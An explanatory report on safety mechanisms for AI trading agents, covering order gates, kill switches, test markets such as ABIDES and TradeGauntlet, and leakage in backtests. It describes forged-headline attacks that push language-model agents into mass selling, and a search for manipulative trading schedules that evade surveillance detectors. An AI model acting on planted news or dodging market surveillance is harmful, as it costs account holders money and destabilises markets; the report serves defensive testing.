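# Safety mechanisms for AI agents that trade and set prices: test markets, automatic pauses and hard limits

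## How AI agents reach markets and where safeguards act

A market-facing agent is an AI system that places orders or sets prices without a human approving each action. Some agents buy and sell shares through a broker, and others change prices in an online shop. Their mistakes can cost money within seconds, and a completed trade is hard to reverse. Developers therefore try agents out in a test market, a controlled environment where they can trade or set prices without affecting the real market. Exchanges and trading firms automatically pause trading when prices or losses cross a threshold. Firms and brokers also set hard limits on an agent's actions, which are enforced by code outside the model and which the model cannot override.

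### The path of one order

Suppose an agent holds 400 shares of a small company in a brokerage account. The agent runs in a loop, and at each turn its software gives the model recent prices, news and the account's current holdings. At many brokers this now happens through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent call outside data and services. The broker's server offers tools, such as one to fetch a quote and one to place an order, and the tools' descriptions and results go directly into the text the model reads. A headline then reports that the company has misstated its earnings. The model reads it along with its instructions about risk and decides to sell all the shares.

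The model outputs that decision as text, and the surrounding code turns it into an order message that specifies the account, the stock, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares, the type of order and, for some types, a price. The broker checks whether the account holds the shares being sold, whether the customer has permission for this kind of order, and whether the size or price is an obvious typing error. If the order passes, the broker sends it to an exchange. US brokers often send retail orders to a wholesale dealer instead, which fills them itself.

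An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, the list of buy and sell orders waiting there, sorted by price. Here is a small one at the moment the agent's order arrives:

| Waiting orders | Price | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell | $10.10 | 300 |
| Sell | $10.05 | 200 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 100 |
| Buy | $9.95 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.90 | 300 |

A market order trades at whatever price is available. If the agent sends a market order to sell 400 shares, the exchange matches it with the highest offers to buy first, so 100 shares sell at $9.98, 200 at $9.95 and the last 100 at $9.90. The agent receives $3,978, or about $9.95 a share. The highest remaining offer to buy is now $9.90, eight cents lower than before. This drop is the order's market impact, the price change that the order itself causes. Everyone watching the stock, including other agents, now sees the lower price.

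A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept. If the agent had set a limit of $9.95, 300 shares would have sold for a total of $2,988 and the other 100 would have stayed in the order book at $9.95. The limit protects the seller from a very bad price but does not guarantee a sale, so in a falling market the agent may be left holding shares it wanted to sell.

An agent can also sell shares it does not own, which is called a short sale. It borrows 400 shares, sells them for the same $3,978 and must buy 400 back later. If the price drops to $9, buying them back costs $3,600 and the agent keeps $378, less the borrowing fee. If the price rises to $20, the agent pays $8,000 and loses $4,022, and at $50 it loses $16,022. The possible loss has no upper limit because the share price can keep rising, whereas someone who buys 400 shares at $10 with their own money can lose at most $4,000.

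After the trade, the broker updates the account, here to no shares and $3,978 in cash, and the next turn of the loop starts from that position. No step tested whether the headline was true. The broker checks the account and the order, and customers may sell their own shares for any reason. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, point out that forged news is harder to filter than the planted instructions that security tools usually look for, because it reads like ordinary news. One deceived agent moves the price by cents, but in their simulated market, 400 agents that all sold on one fake headline caused a crash in every run.

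### Where each safeguard acts

A safeguard can act at four places on this path, and different people run it at each.

| Place on the path | Safeguards | Who runs them | What sets them off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before deployment | Test market, backtest | Developer or trading firm | A planned trial, with no real orders |
| At the order gate | Hard limits on size, price or loss | Trading firm, broker or both | Every order |
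| During trading | Agent halt, kill switch, fast path | Trading firm, broker or account holder | Losses, odd behaviour or a person's decision |
| At the exchange | Price band, circuit breaker | Exchange | A large price move |

A backtest runs a strategy on recorded past prices. It takes few resources to run, but the recorded prices do not react to the agent's orders, so a backtest would never show the eight cents in the example. The order gate is the program that checks each order against the hard limits before it reaches the market. A trading firm usually has its own gate, and the broker has another.

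Once the agent is trading, an agent halt stops that one agent, or all of one firm's agents, automatically. A kill switch goes further and cancels the open orders as well as blocking new ones. A fast path is rule-based safety code that acts without waiting for the language model to reason. At the exchange, a price band forbids trades outside a moving range around a recent average price, and a circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone once a set threshold is crossed. (In machine learning, "circuit breaker" also names an unrelated method of training models, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful output.)

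The law requires professionals to use several of these controls. In the EU, the technical standard RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems, check orders before sending them and keep a kill switch. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers with access to an exchange to run risk checks, under their own control, on every order they let through.

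The four places differ in what their operators know. A firm knows its agent's holdings, instructions and losses so far, but it cannot tell whether several hundred other agents are about to sell the same stock. The exchange sees everyone's orders but not the reasons for them. Neither a price band nor a firm's order gate can therefore replace the other. A price band responds the same way to a forged headline and a real bankruptcy, while an order gate can pass every order in a mass sell-off because each one looks normal on its own.

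A shop's pricing agent reads sales figures and competitors' prices and posts a new price directly, with no broker or exchange in between. Apart from any checks by an online marketplace, only the seller's own code can stop a bad price.

### Three kinds of agent and their speeds

Conventional trading algorithms follow rules that people wrote, such as "sell when the ten-day average price falls below the fifty-day average" or "split this large order into small pieces over the afternoon". Many also use a statistical model to forecast prices. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes such models as black boxes that produce a prediction without a chain of reasoning. But the rule that turns the prediction into an order stays fixed until somebody changes it, and when it goes wrong, an engineer can read the code and find out why.

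Agents trained by reinforcement learning have no such rule to read. Developers have a neural network trade repeatedly in a simulated or recorded market and reward it, typically for profit minus some penalty for risk. Training adjusts the network towards actions that earn more reward. The trained network takes the state of the market and the agent's holdings as input and outputs an action. It may have learned a strategy that is profitable only in the simulator, which is one reason the quality of the test market matters so much for these agents.

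Language-model agents work through text. Xia and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experiences, reasons about a decision, trades and learns from the outcome. Such an agent can respond to events that its programmers did not anticipate, but anyone who can publish text it reads gains some influence over its orders. The kinds of agent also overlap. FLAG-Trader combines a language model with reinforcement learning, and A-Team Insight describes trading firms that feed the output of a slow analytical model, as one input among several, into a fast deterministic algorithm that executes the trades.

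Speed separates these agents by several orders of magnitude. Wang and Saxena collected typical reaction times for older styles of trading from the literature and measured one language-model system themselves:

| Style of trading or system | Reaction time |
| --- | --- |
| High-frequency trading | under 0.0001 seconds |
| Other algorithmic trading | under 0.1 seconds |
| Trading within the day | about 1 second |
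| Trading over days | about 10 seconds |
| TradingAgents | over 240 seconds |

The table has no separate row for reinforcement-learning agents. Their speed depends on the hardware and the size of the network, but a small network usually produces an output within milliseconds, so agents that use one belong with the conventional algorithms.

TradingAgents is an open-source framework modelled on a trading firm, and by October 2026 it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Several copies of a language model play analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk team, and they debate before the system decides. The median decision time was over four minutes across five complete runs in the fastest available configuration, with the smallest model the software supports, so other settings should be slower. This excludes the time needed to send an order to a broker, because the release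 contains no code for that. A simpler agent that makes a single short call to a model can answer in seconds.

A four-minute delay does no harm when an agent rebalances a retirement portfolio once a month, but it matters when the agent has to stop. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. TradingAgents would have completed fewer than four decisions in that time, the first of them based on prices already minutes old. The basic argument for a fast path is that an instruction to stop will probably come too late if it has to pass through the same debate as an instruction to buy.

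Human review of each order may be more feasible than regulators suggest, at least for slower agents. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that having a person review or approve each action is unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading. Kill switches and circuit breakers are among the alternatives under consideration. She is surely right about the hybrid systems that A-Team Insight describes, because the execution algorithm acts far faster than anyone can read. But an agent that deliberates for four minutes leaves plenty of time for a person to check one order. The more likely obstacle there is that nobody will be paying attention, since people hand trading to an agent so that they don't have to watch it.

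### Deployment in late 2026

Retail brokers have moved fastest to give AI agents access to markets. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own agents to its platform, at first for shares only. The agent trades in a separate account and can reach only the money that the customer deposits there. This hard limit is fairly strong as long as the agent only buys shares with cash. The customer gets a notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood presents this as a way to pause trading and does not mention orders already waiting in a book, so disconnecting may not cancel them, as a full kill switch would.

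In the more cautious disclosures beneath the announcement, Robinhood warns that agents may place orders without the customer's input on each one and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It also states that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and it leaves the customer to check that they operate as intended. The account holder therefore operates the halt listed in the table of safeguards above.

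Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, and more than 150,000 by September, according to Wang and Saxena. In late October the company told investors that the accounts held over $250 million and that customers could now run an agent inside the app, without an outside tool such as Claude Code (a Chinese version of the call is in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). These figures work out to roughly one agent account for every 185 customers and an average of perhaps $1,700 per account, on a platform that holds almost $400 billion. At that size the immediate danger is to the account holders. To threaten the wider market, agents would need much more money or would have to be concentrated in a few thinly traded stocks.

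Other brokers besides Robinhood also give AI agents access. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a September 2026 review of 14 brokers, seven of which ran their own agent server. Some of these interfaces also cover options, where a single order can lead to far larger losses.

Professional firms use AI widely but give it little authority to trade. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026 and found that 55% used AI in at least one investment process and another 27% were piloting it (InvestmentNews, *Most asset managers are using AI*). Most described it as a tool for efficiency or a "co-pilot", and few let it make decisions. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports much the same in November, with nearly half of the firms in another survey using generative AI in production.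 Where firms do allow autonomy, it tends to come early in the path to market. According to the CFA Institute, the hedge fund manager Man Group confirmed in 2025 that it had deployed AlphaGPT, a system that generates, codes and backtests trading ideas by itself.

Traders expect this to last, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, though their own jobs are at stake (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Some trading executives disagree. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, they describe hedging, the management of risk positions and bond markets as ripe for automation, and one of them wonders whether a desk might prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a supervising risk manager to ten traders. Even that desk would have a risk manager to watch the agents, whereas the owner of a retail agent account has to do it alone.

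## Building a test market for a trading agent

The owner of a retail agent account cannot watch every order, so how the agent behaved in tests before it got the money matters. Developers use four main kinds of test, which run roughly from least to most realistic. They differ in what the agent sees and whether its trades move prices.

### Four kinds of test

A backtest often has one recorded price per minute or per day, and the developer adds any news the agent would have read at the time. The program fills each order at the recorded price and reports the trades and the profit. In the earlier example, it would probably fill the whole 400-share sale at about $10 and report $4,000, instead of the $3,978 the agent would have received from orders in the book.

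A replay reconstructs the order book from a record of every order and cancellation. The test now matches the agent's shares with the buy orders waiting at that moment, so it gives the right average price of about $9.95. The replay then continues as if the sale had never happened. A buyer who placed an order at $9.98 a second later still places it, although in reality the falling price might have scared that buyer off.

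Only a simulated market contains other traders who can react to the agent. The developer supplies a program for each of these traders, a set of exchange rules and usually a path for the share's underlying value. The simulator logs every order with its sender and time. Prices respond to the agent because the other traders see its orders, but the response is realistic only if those traders behave like real ones.

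Paper trading gives the agent live prices and news but simulates the execution of its orders. The agent faces real unexpected events, and a language model cannot recall the outcomes from its training data because they have not happened yet. However, testing cannot run faster than real time, and the market does not react to the agent's orders because they never reach it.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | Do prices respond to the agent? |
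| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backtest | Recorded prices and news | Trades and profit | No |
| Replay | Every recorded order and cancellation | Fills at the depth available at the time | Only while its order uses up waiting offers |
| Simulated market | Programs for the other traders and the exchange | A full log of every trader's orders | Yes, as far as the simulated traders react |
| Paper trading | Live prices and news | Pretend trades in real time | No |

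A developer who cares about market impact therefore needs the simulated market, even though paper trading looks more like real trading. Live trading would not isolate that impact either. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) gives the example of an order for a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. on a particular day. Nobody can observe that day both with and without the order, so nobody can say how much of the price move that followed was due to it.

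### How an agent-based simulator works

ABIDES, short for Agent-Based Interactive Discrete Event Simulation, is an open-source simulator that makes this comparison possible. Every participant, including the exchange, is a separate program, and the programs can communicate only by sending messages through a central program called the kernel. Most traders follow simple rules. Some trade at random, some buy when the price falls below what they think the share is worth, some follow the trend, and market makers keep offers to buy and sell in the order book at the same time.

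The kernel holds a queue of events, each with a delivery time measured to the nanosecond, and repeatedly takes the earliest one. If the receiving agent is still busy, the kernel puts the event back in the queue, timed for when the agent will be free. Otherwise it delivers the event, lets the agent act, and marks the agent as busy for as long as its computation should take. The kernel delays any order the agent sends by that computation time plus the time the message takes to travel over the network.

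These delays make the simulator useful for language-model agents. Suppose an agent that needs four minutes per decision, as TradingAgents does, wakes at 10:00. Its order leaves at 10:04 and trades at whatever price the exchange then offers. The agent also receives any news sent in the meantime only at 10:04. Other traders change the book while the order is on its way, so Byrd and colleagues did not need a separate formula for the gap between the price an agent saw and the price it got.

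The controlled comparison works because ABIDES gives each agent its own stream of random numbers, all generated from one starting number, the seed. With the same seed and settings, the trading day repeats exactly. A researcher can then change one agent, for example by adding the order for a million shares, and run the day again. The changed agent may use more random numbers than before, but the other agents' streams stay the same, so if those agents trade differently, they are reacting to the changed market.

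ABIDES can also replay a recorded period of order-book history, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) explains. A later version offers the interface commonly used to train reinforcement learning agents. According to *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), running many different setups gives the agent more varied experience, so it is less likely to learn the quirks of one market.

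Language models can also play the other traders. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market in which models act as value investors, trend followers or market makers, depending on their instructions. Because the models are too slow to trade continuously, the market runs in rounds, and the software shuffles the order of submissions in each round so that no agent always goes first. The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money. This helps when filling a test market with traders of known types, but it also means that an agent given a badly worded instruction will keep following it after losses begin.

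### What EU rules require before deployment

The EU requires investment firms to do some of this testing. Under RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016, a firm must test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The testing methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working under market stress. The firm must be able to switch it off where necessary. The tests must run in an environment separate from the live systems, which an exchange or vendor may provide.

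Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. Once a year, the firm must run a stress test with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. RTS 6 does not prescribe a particular simulator or set a pass mark.

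Exchanges run a narrower check, the conformance test. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires it to check that the algorithm submits, changes and cancels orders correctly, processes market data and works with the exchange's matching rules. The test also covers what happens when the connection drops, the data feed fails or trading in a share stops and resumes. It doesn't assess whether the algorithm's trading decisions are sound, so an agent that sells everything because of a forged headline could still pass every item.

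Members must separately certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorderly trading and explain how. The exchange must offer either a realistic simulator or test symbols, which are dummy securities for practice orders, but members do not have to use either. The exchange does not have to check whether members' own tests were adequate, so in practice it relies on their word.

None of these rules mentions AI. In February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator published a non-binding briefing that fills part of the gap (ESMA, 2026). *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that firms should retest an algorithm after any change that could affect how it behaves, how risky it is or whether it follows the rules, and that several small changes can together require a new test. A new version of the underlying language model or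 a rewritten prompt would seem to require retesting. This could be a burden for firms that rent a model from a provider that updates it often.

The briefing may also affect brokers that let customers connect their own agents. The law firm Macfarlanes reads it as making the party that executes an order responsible for compliance, even when another party's algorithm started the order. On that reading, an EU broker could hardly say, as Robinhood does, that it does not monitor or audit the agents. But *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, says it is unclear how this would work in practice and suggests that ESMA may have meant only outsourced trading.

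### TradeGauntlet's market, gates and measures

Most tests measure how well an agent trades. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent together with the controls around it, which is closer to what a broker needs to know. Its simulator is much simpler than ABIDES, with a single asset and a single account under test. Prices move in ticks, the smallest allowed step, and order sizes come in lots. Background orders supply 10 lots at each of three price levels on each side of the order book, and the simulator refills them every second. It draws the random events before trading begins, so each combination of agent and control can face the same market.

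Prices respond to the balance between waiting buy and sell orders:

I = (B − A) / max(1, B + A)

Here B is the total quantity waiting to buy and A the total waiting to sell, both including the agent's own orders. The maximum in the denominator only prevents division by zero when the book is empty. With 30 lots on each side, I is zero. If the agent adds an order to buy 20 lots, B rises to 50 and I becomes 20/80, or 0.25.

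The researcher chooses one of three rules for how background prices respond to the imbalance, I. Under the step response, prices shift by two ticks when I passes a threshold, normally 0.4, and otherwise don't move, so the 20-lot order has no effect. Under the linear response, prices shift by κ ticks with a probability equal to the size of I. With κ set to 1, the same order moves prices by one tick in a quarter of the refills, an average of 0.25 ticks per refill. Under the third rule, prices do not respond to I.

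Nandi and colleagues compare two order gates. The per-order gate rejects a limit order if it is larger than twice the reference depth, the typical quantity that others have waiting at the best prices. It also rejects an order that would put the agent's orders at a third price level on one side of the book or trade against one of the agent's own. Because this gate checks the size of each order separately, many small orders can still add up to a large total. The aggregate gate applies the same checks and also caps the total size of the agent's orders on each side, normally at twice the reference depth. Both gates can temporarily block an account that has placed at least 20 orders and cancelled more than nine in ten of them.

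The simulator scores each control on three measures. The first, detection, is the share of sessions in which a surveillance rule raises a conduct alert. Three of the four rules check for signs of spoofing, in which a trader displays orders, moves the price with them, trades on the other side and then cancels the original orders. The fourth flags a self-match, a trade in which the agent is both buyer and seller. Regulators worry about self-matches because they can make a market look busier than it is.

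Prevention concerns how much a trader gains from moving the price. The simulator runs the same session twice under the same gate, once with prices that respond and once with prices that do not, and subtracts the final wealth:

D = V(responsive) − V(unresponsive)

A positive D means that the price response helped the trader, and a gate prevents harm to the extent that it lowers D for a manipulator. D alone does not identify manipulation, because a patient market maker with a legitimate strategy gained more from the response than any manipulative schedule tested under the same conditions.

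A gate can disrupt legitimate trading by leaving orders unfinished, preventing trades and raising false alerts. Short tests can understate this disruption, so a developer who runs only short tests could approve a gate that blocks most of a legitimate trader's volume. In 12-minute sessions with the aggregate gate, a scripted market maker that quoted in large sizes lost about 14% of its volume. In one-hour sessions it lost 75%, because the block on frequent cancellers kept locking it out.

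### Two Claude models under the gates

The language-model experiment had 1,680 sessions, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reason for any rejection, and answered with new orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker and earn the difference between its buying and selling prices. In half of the sessions, the prompt included one sentence reminding the model about proper conduct. The whole study cost $18.60, so a broker could afford to run a similar test.

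Neither model set off an alert while buying. Haiku completed only about 60% of the order, while Sonnet completed nearly all of it. For market making, the table shows two-sided fills, which are the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, averaged over the complete sessions.

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills (lots) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
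| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Every alert in the study was a self-match, meaning the model had placed a new order that crossed one of its own waiting orders. Sonnet did this in a third of its sessions when it had neither a gate nor a reminder, and Haiku rarely did.

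The gates necessarily removed all of these alerts, because they block the orders that would trigger them. The self-match rule cannot fire when a gate rejects any order that would trade against the agent's own orders. One of the spoofing rules cannot fire either, because it requires a total of at least three times the reference depth and the aggregate gate allows only twice. Zero alerts under a gate therefore confirm that the gate works as built, but they are little evidence of whether the model's decisions improved. A developer can learn more about those decisions from the log of rejected orders.

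The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots, about 15%. In that log, of the 89 orders the gate rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have been self-matches and only 9 exceeded the new cap. Most of the lost trading therefore came from a rule unrelated to Sonnet's problem. A gate that blocked only self-matches might have removed the alerts with much less lost trading, but the experiment did not include one.

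In the ungated runs, the reminder cut the number of Sonnet sessions with alerts from 10 to 2, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku had few alerts to begin with, and the reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots with no detectable benefit. Developers who add such a line to a prompt should test it on the model they will deploy. These figures are only a rough guide, because Nandi and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and dropped the 7 to 8% of sessions that contained an unreadable reply.

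### Why the assumed price response matters

With the step response, the choice of threshold can determine whether the aggregate gate's cap stops manipulation. The cap limits the agent to 20 lots on each side, which produces an imbalance of 0.25, as in the example above. With the threshold at 0.4, the agent can never trigger a price move by this route, and the cap cut a scripted manipulator's gain from 48 tick-lots per session to zero (a tick-lot is a gain of one tick on one lot). With the threshold at 0.2, the cap left the gain at 48. Neither threshold was based on real data.

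Nandi and colleagues therefore fitted the response to records of five Nasdaq stocks from 21 June 2012. Over most of the trading day, they compared each second's imbalance in the order book with the price change over the next second, measured in half-spreads (half the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell). A one-unit rise in imbalance predicted a move of 0.35 half-spreads for Intel and 0.48 for Microsoft, but at most 0.03 for Apple, Amazon and Google.

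The order book's effect looks small for the second group when measured in half-spreads because those stocks had wide spreads, with each half-spread covering several ticks. Measured in ticks, the effect ranged only from 0.13 for Apple to 0.24 for Microsoft, and the large difference between the groups disappeared. The simulator's half-spread is exactly one tick, so converting from either unit is defensible, but the choice changes how much a manipulator of Apple shares appears to gain.

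The fit also measures what tends to follow an imbalance, which may differ from what one trader's orders cause. To check this, the team placed test orders in an ABIDES market with 1,116 simulated traders and compared each run with an identical one without the orders. Orders near the best price and equal in size to the reference depth moved the price by 0.09 half-spreads after one second, close to the 0.05 to 0.07 that the Intel and Microsoft fits predict. Orders six times as large also moved it by 0.09, but the fits predict 0.17 to 0.24. If real markets behave like ABIDES, the linear and fitted responses overstate both how far large orders can move the price and the benefit of capping them.

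### Searching for weak points

The language models had legitimate tasks, so their sessions are weak evidence of what a determined manipulator could do. Nandi and colleagues used a search program to look for trading schedules that profit from the price response without raising an alert. They ran 24 searches, one for each pairing of four levels of control with six price responses, and tested each schedule on 100 new market paths. None of the 2,400 sessions set off a conduct alert.

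The gains depended heavily on the assumed response. These are the averages in tick-lots per session for the four smoother responses:

| Price response | No gate | Cap at twice reference depth | Cap at reference depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, κ = 1 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Fitted to Microsoft | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Fitted to Intel | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Fitted to Apple | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

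On these figures, the looser cap barely reduces the gain for Microsoft. A larger search then found a better ungated schedule that the original search had missed, worth 5.0 tick-lots. Measured against that schedule, the cap removes about 44% of the gain. These search results are lower bounds on the possible gain, so a weak search can make a control look useless or better than it is. The stricter cap reduced the gains more consistently, but it shut out the larger legitimate market makers almost entirely.

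A learned detector, a small statistical model that uses seven features of a trader's orders over a session, did much better than the written rules. It flagged all 2,400 searched sessions, but also 15 of 100 sessions of the legitimate large market maker. A simpler measure, the ratio of order messages to completed trades, caught 76% of the searched sessions and falsely flagged 22 of the market maker's 100. A search for schedules that would avoid all three detectors at once found none. However, the learned detector had trained on schedules of the same general type, so it may not detect other kinds of manipulation as well.

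The simulator's calm prices had made profitable evasion look easier than it was. When the team used recorded Intel and Microsoft prices instead, the ungated schedules set off alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 test periods. A new search on the recorded prices reduced this to 3 or 4 of 30, but the trading gain held up only under the Microsoft fit, at 2.6 tick-lots per session. It fell by about 70% under the linear response and was no longer detectable under the Intel fit.

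Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to take over the search, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They tried only one wording of the request, and one model's refusal does not stop anyone from running an ordinary search program, which needs no language model.

### Central banks' own simulations

TradeGauntlet has one account, so it cannot show what happens when many agents act alike, which is the central banks' main concern. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank are working together on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. The project will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules and look for conditions that make their decisions move together. According to a BIS poster, the team will also examine behaviour under stress and explore ways to influence it. The project was still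 under way in June 2026, with a proof of concept and a report planned.

A working paper in the European Central Bank's series already has results, from a simpler setting. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, study investors who must decide whether to take their money out of a fund early. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are AI agents that make a choice and the rest always stay. Anyone who leaves early receives 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives

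(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, describes the strength of the economy. Take θ = 0.6. If nobody leaves, staying pays 1.2. If 29 others leave, it pays only about 0.79, and the last investor should leave too. The two choices pay the same when exactly 20 others leave. Below θ = 0.5 everyone should leave whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the right choice depends on what the others will do.

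The paper compares Q-learning agents with copies of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025. The Q-learning agents use a simple form of reinforcement learning. They play 500,000 practice rounds and keep a running estimate of each choice's payoff. After each round, they set the new estimate to nine-tenths of the old one plus one-tenth of the latest payoff. The DeepSeek R1 agents read the rules and decide without practice.

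In the middle range, the Q-learning agents all switched from leaving to staying at the same point, about θ = 0.56, across repeated runs. The language models split between staying and leaving, despite identical prompts and a setting meant to minimise randomness. Their written reasoning shows that those that stayed expected the others to cooperate, while those that left assumed either the worst or that each investor was equally likely to stay or leave.

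Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. The fund now paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise nothing, which left the average payoff the same. The language models calculated that average and behaved almost as before, but the Q-learning agents began to leave even when staying was clearly better. Each default cut their estimate of the payoff from staying by a tenth. Once that estimate fell below the certain payoff from leaving, they stayed only in occasional random trials. These trials became rarer as training went on, so the agents had few chances to correct the estimate.

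The language models did better when each privately received a slightly different, noisy reading of θ instead of the true value. They all reasoned that the others would leave below some cutoff, and their behaviour closely matched the theory. The Q-learning agents left too often when the readings were imprecise.

The paper concludes that the type of AI matters greatly for financial stability. The evidence is good within the game, but the game is far from a real market. It has no order book or news, and the prompt gives the language models the exact payoff formula, which makes the default problem an easy calculation. The comparison is more useful as a lesson in testing. With a single investor, both kinds of agent chose almost exactly as they should, and they differed in coordination only when 30 of them played together, so a firm that plans to run many copies of one agent should put them in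 the same test market.

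## What a test market cannot show

Testing still has weaknesses even with a realistic order book and many simulated traders. The most common problem with agents built on language models is that the model's training data may include what happened in the historical period used for the test.

### Memorised history

In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Wang and Saxena showed the tweet to language models that held 300 shares, as if it had just appeared. With Obama's name in the text, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of its decisions. In 98 of the 116 replies in which it did not sell, it named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the only change to the tweet was to replace Obama's name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. The model had mostly recognised this particular hoax,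 but a developer who ran only the original version would have concluded that it was good at spotting hoaxes in general.

Memory also inflates profits in backtests, a problem researchers call look-ahead leakage. Ordinary look-ahead errors are in the data, where an engineer can find and remove them. For example, a program might give the agent Friday's closing price on Friday morning. A language model, however, carries later events in its weights. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a test in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk.

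*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the effect on five published agents, including TradingAgents. All five ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The team compared a half-year in 2021 with one in 2024, chosen because the market rose by about 13.5% in both. The agents' Sharpe ratios (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns) were 51 to 62% lower in the later period. When the team altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing price histories with random ones, 69 to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

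Leakage probably does not explain the whole drop. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out that comparing scores before and after the cutoff cannot by itself separate leakage from skill. A strategy can also stop working because the market has changed, and *Profit Mirage* compares only one pair of periods. Luck also affects scores. Earlier studies had tested language-model strategies on three to eight stocks over a few months. Ren and colleagues describe a backtest of more than 100 stocks over 20 years in which most of the reported advantage disappeared.

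Developers who still want to test on old data usually rely on the vendor's stated training cutoff, the model's own account of what it knows, or an instruction to answer as of a past date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all three with 2,226 dated facts about US inflation, interest rates, share prices and similar figures. The paper scored recall only on facts a model could not get right by repeating last month's value, which left chance accuracy at about 27%. GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% of the facts it said it did not know right. Telling it to assume a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged, so the instruction made the model's prior knowledge harder to detect without reducing it.

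Stated cutoffs did better than the other two in one respect, because their errors were on the safe side. Llama 3.3's recall fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023, and Ren and colleagues report another study in which 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months before the stated date. In such cases, a test that begins after the stated date starts later than it needs to. But Qian and colleagues place the end of a model's knowledge where recall has fallen halfway to chance, so the model may still know some later facts. Starting after the model's public release is safer, provided the vendor has not updated the model since and the agent cannot search the web for the outcome.

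Such a test is short and has to start over with each new model. In one forward test in the survey, eight of the nine models failed to make a profit, but the S&P 500 also lost 6.9% over the 24 trading days of the test, so the result reflects those five weeks as much as the models. The first version of another benchmark reported that most models failed to beat simply holding the shares, but the revised version reported that most beat it.

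Some researchers avoid the trade-off by training a separate model for each year on text published by then. One such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two models trained without this restriction. If its score is free of leakage, then leakage accounts for at most 38 to 46% of the others' apparent skill. But these models are small, and nobody would deploy one in place of a frontier model. For the agent that will actually trade, a simple check is to change names and details, as Wang and Saxena did. This can reveal memorisation but cannot rule it out, because models can often work out a hidden company name or date from small clues.

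### Many agents at once

A test with one account also cannot show a mass sell-off like the one Wang and Saxena simulated, in which hundreds of agents react to the same news.

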